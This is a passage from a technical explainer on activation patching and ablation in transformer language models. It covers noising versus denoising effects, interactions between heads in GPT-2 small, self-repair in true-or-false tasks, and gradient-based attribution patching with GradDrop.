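In trained models, the choice of prompts matters most to how closely noising effects agree with pure indirect effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by each measure, then compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the corrupted prompt changed only one word, from singular to plural. On the name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509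 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15.

Choosing similar prompts makes the two methods agree, but both may then miss part of the mechanism. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, it still repeats a name in the same place, so the outputs of heads that detect repetition change little. None of the four induction heads then ranks in the top 26 under noising. When the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names instead, one of those heads, L5H5, ranks second of all 144 heads.

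### The name mover L9H9

L9H9 is the name mover with the largest pure indirect effect, +2.575. Its interaction is −2.281, so its noising effect is only +0.294.

These figures are easier to interpret beside the net effect. Both prompts in a pair end with the same word, so giving all 144 heads their corrupted outputs reproduces the corrupted run at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. This lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on average, so 3.68 is the net effect of the change of prompt. With the corrupted run set to zero, the four runs for L9H9 are:

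| | L9H9 corrupted | L9H9 clean |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model corrupted | 0 | 2.58 |
| Rest of the model clean | 3.39 | 3.68 |

L9H9 alone can produce 70 percent of the net effect, and the rest of the model can produce 92 percent without it. These add up to 162 percent, but the two together produce 100 percent, and the interaction of −2.281 is the overlap.

L9H9 raises the logit difference in both backgrounds, by 2.575 when the rest of the model is corrupted and by 0.294 when it is clean. The figure of −2.281 is the difference between these two measurements, so +2.575 and −2.281 should not be read as two opposing pathways. Treating them that way gives a degree of suppression of 1 − 0.294 / 4.856, or about 0.94, almost the same as in the two-path example. In that example, however, a refusal component actually lowers the score by 0.7.

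Redundancy alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a score is 1 if either a head or its bypass is active, and 0 otherwise. The pure indirect effect is 1 and the noising effect is 0, so the interaction is −1, although nothing in the model lowers the score.

An opposing path can also contribute to a negative interaction if it is active only in the clean run. The name movers have such a path, because the negative heads respond to their prediction of "Mary". In the denoising run, the prompt normally doesn't contain "Mary", so the negative heads have no earlier copy to attend to and this path is largely inactive. The four runs for L9H9 are not enough to determine how much of the −2.281 comes from redundancy and how much from the negative heads, which would take an intervention on both sets of heads.

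### Heads that each ranking misplaces

The table gives the averages for ten of the circuit's 26 heads, with their ranks among all 144 from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
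| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | +0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |
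| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Name movers and most of the backup heads that resemble them have a positive pure effect and a negative interaction, so noising underrates them. L9H6 is the most extreme case, falling from rank 2 to rank 142 under noising, just above the two negative heads. Wang and colleagues found that replacing L9H6's output sharply reduced the logit difference when the other heads were frozen. When later heads can respond, they more than compensate for this loss, and replacing L9H6's output raises the logit difference by 0.473. An analyst who saw only the noising result would conclude that this name mover works against the right answer.

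Heads that detect repetition show the reverse pattern. Their pure effects are close to zero, and nearly all of their noising effect is interaction. The prompt in the denoising run contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so a signal that one of the names has occurred twice can't steer the name movers from one to the other. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank in the top 26 by noising effect. By pure effect, eight of them drop out and L5H5 barely stays in. The S-inhibition head L8H6 falls from first to 133rd.

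Both rankings put the negative name movers at the bottom. Their interactions are positive because other heads partly compensate for them in the clean run, so they do less harm there than in the corrupted run.

These are averages over widely varying prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect was larger than the size of its mean, so a head's average can be a poor guide to its effect on a particular prompt.

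### Interactions between pairs of heads

A head's interaction is with the rest of the model as a whole, so it can't reveal which other heads are involved. For that, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads in pairs, giving each head its output from the corrupted prompt:

Effect of ablating A and B = noising effect of A + noising effect of B + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction is the change in either head's noising effect when the other head has already been removed. It is the same whichever head the researcher removes first.

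All 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a head that detects or records repetition had a negative cross-interaction, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. Each head matters less without the other, as expected of consecutive steps in a process. The eight pairs of S-inhibition heads and negative name movers had positive cross-interactions. Without the S-inhibition head L8H6, the effects of the negative name movers L10H7 and L11H10 shrank from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41, respectively, so about half of the harm done by each depended on L8H6.

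Repetition detectors and negative heads both interact positively with the model as a whole, but their cross-interactions with the same S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. The sign of a head's overall interaction is therefore weak evidence about its role.

The same is true of the backup heads. Four of the eight resemble name movers and have negative interactions, which suggests that they duplicate the name movers' work and should matter more once the name movers are ablated. But for three of the four, ablating all three name movers changed the noising effect by less than 0.02. Another backup head, L10H2, had an interaction of only −0.07, but its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 went from harmful to helpful, with its effect rising from −0.36 to +0.24.

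Ablating the three name movers also changed the effect of L10H7, from −1.25 to +0.27. The cross-interaction is therefore +1.52, and it is the same in either order of ablation. Ablating L10H7 first would make the loss from ablating the name movers 1.52 larger than it is in the intact model. L10H7 normally offsets that much of the loss by suppressing "Mary" less when the name movers are gone. This is evidence of a real opposing path, which the four runs for L9H9 could not provide.

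Pairs of MLP blocks can also interact. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the MLP block in layer 1 reduced its preference for later years by 0.374, and ablating the block in layer 2 reduced it by 0.517. Ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Each block partly compensates when the other is ablated, so testing them one at a time understates their combined effect.

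### When the whole circuit is gone

The noising effects of the circuit's 26 heads add up to 5.66, but ablating all 26 together lowers the logit difference by only 4.75. The cross-interactions within the circuit must therefore add up to about −0.91. That total covers about 67 million groups of two or more heads, so large positive and negative terms could easily cancel within it.

Ablating the other 118 heads with the circuit intact caused a drop of 1.44. If the two groups acted independently, ablating all 144 heads would cause a drop of 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual drop was 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating the circuit alone. The difference between the actual and expected drops is a cross-interaction of −2.52 (the figures are rounded), and the pattern held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

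Removing the circuit first takes the logit difference 4.75 below its normal value, which is about 1.07 lower than in the corrupted run. The model then leans further toward "John" than it would with no information about the names in the original prompt. Removing the remaining heads as well raises the logit difference by about 1.07. These heads therefore switch from supporting "Mary" to supporting "John" when the circuit is removed.

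The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it, and by that measure the outside heads contribute 1.44 to the right answer. This is correct when the circuit works, but the sign is wrong when the circuit has failed. Predicting what a model will do after losing a mechanism requires removing the mechanism and testing the remaining parts in that state.

### Blind spots of single-site patching

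Patching one component at a time may be unable to detect an interaction between two particular components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) identifies which interactions this method cannot detect.

Suppose head A feeds head B. Reduce each head's output to one number, a or b, with a clean value of 0, and suppose that B responds to A so that b = a/2. Here are two possible accounts of the score:

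Score = a + b

Score = a + b + 10a(b − a/2)

The extra term is zero when a researcher patches A and lets B respond, because b then equals a/2. It is also zero when the researcher patches only B, because a stays at 0. The two accounts therefore agree on every single-site experiment. But if the researcher sets a to 1 and holds b at 0, the first account gives a score of 1 and the second gives −4.

Kadu and colleagues calculated how much single-site patching leaves undetermined in this idealized setting, where each head responds linearly to earlier ones. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients, and patching fixes only 7 combinations of them, leaving 30.0 percent of the dimensions undetermined. With five components, it fixes 16 combinations of 56 coefficients, leaving 71.4 percent undetermined. If A's output reaches B through a normalization step instead, only terms of degree 5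 or higher can go undetected, and if it passes through a softmax, no polynomial term can.

Connections between components in real models are noisy rather than exactly linear, and the noise helps single-site patching detect interactions. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single-site patching always picked up at least a trace of every cubic interaction, though often only a faint one. In 171 of the runs, the interaction predicted by the connection between the two components had a mean square more than ten times as large under joint patching as under single-site patching.

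### A four-run test for two heads

To test for such interactions directly, Kadu and colleagues replace the outputs of two heads separately and together. Write u and v for the replacement outputs of A and B, and 0 for a clean output:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0) is the effect of replacing B's output while A is clean, and Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) is the effect of the same replacement after A has changed. T is zero if these two effects are equal. Ordinary patching of A doesn't measure Y(u, 0), because changing A also changes B's output.

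They applied the test to the name task, with four S-inhibition heads as A and the three name movers as B. Each run tested one pair of heads on one prompt, using 256 combinations of replacement outputs. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by 2.62 percent of its typical size (a root mean square over the combinations). The largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4 percent.

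A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small effect in all eight sentence templates. A planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive, because most of the control effects were too close to numerical noise. The result therefore remains exploratory under the rules set in advance.

The two studies hold different things fixed, which may explain why one measured a change of 2.62 percent and the other measured interactions as large as −2.281. The interaction for L9H9 compares the head's effect in an otherwise clean model with its effect in an otherwise corrupted one, so everything else changes at once and later heads can respond. Kadu and colleagues keep the prompt clean, change one earlier head, and force the name mover to produce a chosen output.

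Forcing that output removes the main way in which S-inhibition heads influence name movers, which is by changing where they attend and so what they write. The cross-interaction for a pair of heads leaves this influence in place. If both measures use the same replacement outputs, their definitions imply:

Cross-interaction = −T + [Y(A replaced, B responding) − Y(A replaced, B held clean)]

The bracket is the part of the change that comes from B's response to A. A small T means that the two heads' effects on the score nearly add when their outputs are fixed. T does not measure how much one head changes the other's output, so a small T is consistent with a large cross-interaction. The result covers only these pairs of heads, so interactions elsewhere in the circuit could still be large.

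### Which effects to report

The choice between these measurements depends partly on cost. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, each prompt pair requires the following runs in addition to one clean and one corrupted run:

| What to measure | Additional runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Noising effects | 144 | Underrates heads whose work others can do |
| Pure indirect effects | 144 | Misses heads that need a clean context |
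| Both, and the interaction | 288 | Does not identify the interacting heads |
| Both, plus noising of every pair | 10,584 | Misses interactions among three or more heads |
| Noising of every combination of heads | About 2 × 10⁴³ | Impossible in practice |

Noising is the right way to predict what happens when one component fails in normal use. It is a poor way to choose which components a researcher can safely remove together, since several heads may each look dispensable only because the others remain. Denoising shows what a component's output can do by itself. On the name task, it would miss most of the heads that identify the repeated name.

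Measuring both takes twice as much computation, but it is worthwhile because it shows which scores depend heavily on the background. Ikram and VanderWeele argue that an interaction is informative about a disease rather than a statistical nuisance, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of networks. The ambiguous signs above limit how much an interaction can show about a head's role, but a large interaction is still a good reason to run a joint test. The interaction also depends on the corrupted prompt, so a study should report its prompts alongside the measured value.

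Testing a claim about several components requires intervening on them together. Testing every pair is feasible in a model as small as GPT-2 small, but for larger sets, researchers have to guess which components belong together. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they already suspected that the name movers formed a group. Kadu and colleagues' test takes less compute for a single known connection, since it needs only two extra runs for each combination of replacement outputs.

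Joint tests can also mislead if they cover a different range of values from the single-site tests. In one comparison, Kadu and colleagues let the single-site patches go beyond the clean and replacement values, while the joint patches used only the replacement values. In 105 of the 185 runs, joint patching then appeared worse than single-site patching at detecting some interactions. When both used the same range, the number fell to 9.

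## Ablation and self-repair in a true-or-false task

An ablation would do less damage than expected if later components were already opposing the ablated one. The term "self-repair" suggests a different explanation, in which spare components take over when a researcher ablates one.

The backup name mover heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small were the first known example of self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) later found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and resample-ablated whole attention layers. For most prompts and layers, the damage was smaller than the layer's direct contribution to the answer. They had expected it to be at least as large, since later layers would also lose information they needed.

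In McGrath and colleagues' examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the predicted word after the ablation. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads in place of severed ones. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the score of the predicted word, lowered it less after the ablation. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain either pattern.

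McDougall and colleagues measured how much reduced opposition matters in the name task. They ablated the three name movers and recorded how much the direct contribution of every later head changed. The two negative name movers, which suppress copying, accounted for 39 percent of the total change. Other heads did not strongly oppose the right name in the intact model but began to support it after the ablation. The researchers found that these heads worked by a different mechanism.

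### A noisy effect with several causes

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text. They resample-ablated single attention heads in several families of models and defined:

Self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

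Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the later changes exceeded the loss, so ablating a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

One of them is layer normalization. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so normalization divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the original logit in the example is 15 and the old divisor is 1.02 times the new one. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so normalization alone could explain nearly all of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat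 the number as a rough guide.

The other mechanism is a reduction in opposition from MLP neurons. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but which neurons these were varied from token to token. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of the tokens studied.

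Rushing and Nanda also proposed a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers work by reducing the error remaining in the prediction. A later head may therefore do what an earlier one did not. The backup heads of the name task sometimes copy names in ordinary text, which suggests that backup is not their only function. However, self-repair did not seem to occur for induction heads and previous token heads, so the hypothesis can't cover every component.

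### One or two neurons behind a verdict

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, asking each model whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

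The outcome measure is the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right answer minus the average logit of the words for the wrong answer. Ahmad and colleagues add the margin for the true statement to the margin for its false partner.

Ahmad and colleagues chose components to test by looking only at the models' weights. A component qualified if its output strongly raised or lowered the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake", in English or another language. Most were single MLP neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or combinations of neurons. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, reliably supported the right answer for both true and false statements.

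Giving the core the value it takes on the partner statement lowered the combined margin by 52.7 to 56.6 percent, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as the core's share of the total effect. However, swapping every component this way would turn each prompt into its partner and reverse the verdict, taking Llama's margin from 7.78 to −7.78, a drop of 200 percent. The cores therefore account for 26 to 28 percent of a complete reversal, which is still a lot for one or two neurons.

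### The dose axis

Any value that a researcher gives a core neuron can be compared with the two values it takes naturally on a pair of statements. Let a be its activation on the current statement, a′ its activation on the partner, m the midpoint between them, and v the value the researcher inserts. Ahmad and colleagues define:

Dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite class. A dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint, where it carries no information about whether the statement is true. Doses between −1 and +1 stay within the range the pair covers.

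Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, and its average over the dataset is 2. The standard interventions then give these doses:

| Intervention | Inserted value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | +1 | +1 |
| Swap with the partner | Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Mean ablation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
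| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Resample ablation, from a true statement | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample ablation, from a false statement | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Zero ablation does not remove the neuron's signal in this example. It pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement when the input is the true statement, and it doubles the signal that the statement is false when the input is the false one.

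Mean ablation works well for this pair but can fail for others. If a second pair has activations of 2.6 and 2.4, inserting the same average of 2 gives the true statement a dose of −5, because the two natural values are so close together. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which prompt supplies the value. If half of those prompts are true and half false, the intervention is equally likely to leave the signal almost unchanged or to reverse it.

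With these methods, the dose therefore depends on the activations and differs from pair to pair, so the researcher doesn't choose it. The problem also arises in the name task, where Ahmad and colleagues calculated that mean ablation would fall outside the natural range for 8 percent of prompt pairs with the name mover L9H9 and for 40 percent with L9H6.

Varying doses could explain some of the noise in earlier studies. If a later component always responds to the core in the same way, a dose near +1 would produce almost no apparent repair and a dose near −1 would produce a lot. But this remains a hypothesis about Rushing and Nanda's results, because ordinary text has no natural partner and so no defined dose.

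### Counterweights and relays

To see how other components respond, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a chosen dose and measured each component's contribution in the altered model. They replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core receives the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the verdict margin fell. A positive contribution supports the right answer and a negative one opposes it. In models with two core neurons, they changed both together.

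They found that, for most components, the result was close to a straight line:

Contribution = own part + gain × dose

At a dose of 0, the core has the same value on both statements. If a component's contribution still differs between them, the information must have reached it by another route. This contribution at a dose of 0 is the component's own part. The gain is the change in the contribution per unit of dose. A component with a negative gain is a counterweight, like L10H7 in the name task. A component with a positive gain is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. The own part can differ between true and false statements, but the gain is the same for both.

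Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +0.5 and −0.5 to check the predictions. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a gain reliably different from zero. The last column in the table gives the share of variance that the lines explained at the two new doses.

| Model | Core neurons | Margin | Margin after swapping the core | Components tested | Counterweights | Relays | Variance explained |
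|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

The number of counterweights is a poor guide to how much they matter. Llama has the most, but their gains total only about −0.1 per statement. Moving the core from +1 to 0 would therefore release about 0.2 across a pair, compared with a margin of 7.78. In Qwen, a single counterweight has a gain of −1.16.

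The straight line is also only an approximation. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about one sixth of the line's squared error when predicting responses at the new doses. The test shows only that the components respond smoothly and roughly in proportion to the dose.

The weights provide separate evidence that these connections exist before any intervention. Gains tended to be larger where the core's output aligned more closely with the weights through which the component reads the residual stream, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This alignment does not predict whether a component is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates with a component's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as with the gain, so the relationship is not specific to the gain.

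### A counterweight in Gemma

The clearest large counterweight in Gemma is L38.n7088, a neuron in layer 38 that raises the logit of "wrong". Its contribution, summed over the true and false statements, changes with the dose as follows:

| Dose to the core | Contribution of L38.n7088 |
|---|---|
| +1 (intact model) | −2.1 |
| −1 (opposite class) | +1.1 |
| −3 | +3.3 |
| −5 | +3.8 |
| −7 | +3.9 |

In the intact model, the core pushes toward the right answer and L38.n7088 pushes against the core. At a dose of −1, the core pushes toward the wrong answer, so the neuron, which still pushes against the core, now supports the right answer. Its contribution changes sign because the core's signal has reversed, without any change in how the neuron responds to that signal.

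The rise from −2.1 to +3.9 overstates what an ablation would do. A dose of −7 is far outside the natural range. For the example neuron with natural values of 3 and 1, it would mean an activation of −5. The response also levels off at these extremes: the line fitted between −1 and +1 would predict about +9.7 at −7, well above the measured +3.9. An ablation removes the core's signal without reversing it, which corresponds to a dose of 0. There the line puts the neuron's contribution at about −0.4. The ablation would thus reduce L38.n7088's opposition to the right answer by about 1.7, leaving a slight opposition.

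The base version of Gemma, which was only pretrained, also has this counterweight, so instruction tuning did not create it. In that model, the same neuron's contribution rose from −1.0 to +3.8 over the same range of doses.

### Release or replacement

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation releases an opposition that was already present. The usual alternative is that spare components switch on when the main ones fail. A single ablation cannot always separate these accounts. In the table, a later component either opposes an early one or replaces it:

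| Account | State of the model | Early component | Later component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Intact | +1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Release | Early component ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement | Intact | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Replacement | Early component ablated | 0 | +0.7 | 0.7 |

Under both release and replacement, ablating a component with a direct effect of 1 lowers the score by only 0.3, so self-repair is 0.7. Under release, the early component also has an indirect effect of −0.7 through the later one, which is inconsistent mediation. Its net effect was therefore 0.3 from the start, and nothing remains of the behavior after the ablation. Under replacement, 70 percent of the behavior survives. Someone trying to remove an unsafe behavior would need to know which of these had happened.

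One clue is that L38.n7088, a later component, strongly opposes the right answer in the intact model, as the release account predicts. A contribution near zero would be harder to interpret. For example, a component with an own part of +0.5 and a gain of −0.5 would contribute nothing in the intact model, at a dose of +1, and +0.5 in the ablated model, at a dose of 0. Anyone who compared only these two models would conclude that a spare had switched on, even though the component's coupling to the core had been offsetting its own contribution before the ablation.

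Intermediate doses help with such cases because a component that switches on only after serious damage should stay at its resting level at first and then rise, while a counterweight should change steadily from the start. At +0.5 and −0.5, most of the components tested appeared to change steadily. However, the fit is weighted toward components with large effects, and one sizable counterweight in Mistral did not follow its line at the new doses.

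Steady change is also compatible with iterative inference. A head that does more of a job when earlier heads have done less would have a positive own part and a negative gain, which would make it a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition. Rushing and Nanda had already found similar graded behavior in GPT-2 medium. When they added one head's output back into its own input, the head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added. The dose experiments are therefore evidence against a sudden switch, but they don't rule out gradual replacement.

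Ahmad and colleagues also do not rule out layer normalization as a cause of self-repair. They found that it could explain at most 4.5 percent of the change in three strong counterweights they checked. But they had replaced the core's value with another one, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream. They accept that deleting a component tends to shrink it, and that normalization then contributes to self-repair. Their claim to have found a single explanation is therefore too strong.

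The study also covers only one task and reads the verdict from a single position, right after the word "Answer:". All the components studied had legible connections to words about truth, so a spare component without them would have been left out. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may therefore not hold for other parts of these models. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some components may have almost no gain in the intact model and become active only under ablation. They suggest that released counterweights might also explain why refusals partly recover after ablation, but they did not test this.

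### A second look at the backup heads

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name task, using the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where they can respond to the core. Seven of these followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7, the copy suppression head, had by far the largest gain, −0.89. The other negative name mover, L11H10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers set L10H7 to the same dose as the core. L11H10 apparently receives much of the core's signal through L10H7.

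Among the backup heads, L11H2 and L10H2 had the largest gains, −0.13 and −0.08. Both also changed considerably when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all three name movers. L10H2's steady response to the dose suggests that the name movers' signal normally offsets part of its contribution. This would explain why its effect grew after that ablation, which had made it look like a spare.

Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, barely changed in the same ablation. L10H10 and L10H1 also barely responded in the dose experiment, with gains of −0.018 and −0.004. L9H0 is in the same layer as two of the name movers and before the third, so ablating them cannot change its output.

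These three heads fit neither account well, since they don't reduce their opposition much or take over much work. Wang and colleagues' selection method may explain why these heads were listed as backups. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, a head qualified if its direct effect exceeded a 2 percent threshold after the name movers were ablated. A head that contributed the same amount before and after ablation could therefore qualify. The two studies used different replacement values and measured different effects, so comparing them does not prove that the three heads never compensate. But evidence of self-repair has to include a head's contribution both before and after ablation.

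## Gradient estimates that cancel in Pythia-12B

Patching 144 attention heads one at a time is feasible, but patching every neuron in a large model is not. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, treating each neuron at each token as a separate component. Exact patching needs one run of the model for each activation, and another 2.7 billion runs for the next pair of prompts.

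Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all of these effects at once from gradients:

Estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the score at the clean activation

Suppose patching would raise a neuron's activation from 2 to 5, and the score rises by 0.1 per unit of activation. The estimate is then 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Computing the estimates for every component takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts to get the activations, and one backward pass through the clean run to get the gradients, however many components there are.

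The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly with the activation, but can be far off otherwise. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to connections between components. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27 percent of the variance in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Even so, across three tasks, ranking connections by their estimates recovered known circuits better overall than a slower method based on exact patching. Accuracy also varies between models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 in one robot-control model and 0.089 in another.

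The method cannot be used with some outcome measures. For example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions has its minimum, zero, in the unpatched run. Every gradient there is therefore zero, as Syed and colleagues point out, so every estimate is zero too.

### How a small error hides a component

Suppose patching a component changes the score by +1.00 directly and by −0.90 through later layers, so the net effect is +0.10. The direct route is close to linear, but the indirect route passes through the nonlinear functions of later layers, so its gradient estimate is probably less accurate. The table shows what happens if only the indirect estimate is wrong.

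| Error in the size of the indirect effect | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated net effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.900 | 0.100 |
| 11 percent too small | −0.801 | 0.199 |
| 11 percent too large | −0.999 | 0.001 |
| 22 percent too large | −1.098 | −0.098 |

An 11 percent error in the indirect effect can shrink the estimated net effect a hundredfold, because the indirect effect is nine times the size of the net effect and the error is therefore 99 percent of the net effect. If both routes had been positive, the same error would have changed the estimate from 1.90 to 1.999, or about 5 percent. A 22 percent error in the same direction gives an estimate of nearly the right size but with the wrong sign.

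Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter. They rank components by the size of their estimates, then patch them exactly, starting from the top. An overestimate wastes one run. But a component with an estimate of 0.001 ranks below thousands of less important ones, so they don't check it.

### The missed neurons

Kramár and colleagues were the first to identify this failure, which they found in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test of Pythia-12B, the model had to name Barcelona's country in the clean prompt and Beijing's in the corrupted prompt. The outcome was the model's loss on the answer "Spain". Attribution patching ranked several of the neurons with the largest exact effects far too low.

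To check for cancellation, the researchers divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its net effect. This ratio is 10 in the example above. The median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, and the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 for the three worst misses that their remedy corrected.

A ratio of 5.35 means the indirect effect must have offset most of the direct effect, which puts the degree of suppression at about 0.9. A ratio of 12.2 puts it at about 0.96. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its effects could have cancelled only if two indirect routes conflicted, and the ratio cannot show whether they did. The evidence for cancellation between direct and indirect effects is strong for two neurons on one pair of prompts, but it does not show how common the problem is.

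### GradDrop

The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate with one layer's routes removed at a time:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations, as in ordinary attribution patching.
2. Choose a layer and run the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. The estimates then leave out every route that passes through the layer.
3. Estimate the effect of every component from these gradients.
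4. Repeat for each of the other layers.
5. For each component, add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. The subtraction allows for the component's own layer, since dropping that layer always gives an estimate of zero.

Pythia-12B has 36 layers. Suppose the indirect route in the example runs through a single later layer, and the ordinary estimate is 0.001. Dropping that layer leaves only the direct route, so the estimate becomes 1.00. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 34 layers leaves the estimate at 0.001. The GradDrop score is (1.00 + 34 × 0.001) / 35, or about 0.03. That is less than a third of the true net effect, but about 30 times the original estimate, which may be enough to get the neuron checked. GradDrop scores are useful for ranking components but not for measuring their effects.

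The method needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results. In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, it either reduced the number of missed components or left it unchanged. They recommend it for single pairs of prompts. It helps less with many pairs, because a component whose routes nearly cancel on one pair often has a clear effect on another. They don't use it when estimating the effects of connections, because the opposing routes then get separate scores.

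### Saturated attention

Attribution patching can also miss a component that affects the output by only one route. An attention head turns its relevance scores into weights with a softmax, which is nearly flat when one token has almost all the weight. Suppose there are two tokens and the first one's score is 6 higher, which gives it a weight of 0.998. Patching lowers the gap by 8, to −2, and the weight falls to 0.12. The exact change is −0.88, but the gradient at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the estimate is 0.0025 × −8 = −0.02.

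Here the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a large change. Nothing cancels, so dropping a later layer would not help. Kramár and colleagues instead recalculate the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the model, which adds less than two forward passes of computation. On the Barcelona prompts, this correction did more than GradDrop to find missed attention components.

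*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which two attention scores can stand in for each other. Ablating either one really does have little effect, so the problem is redundancy and not an error in the estimate. Ablating both has a much larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, and the paper adjusts the gradients to approximate this joint effect.

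### Cancellation across prompts

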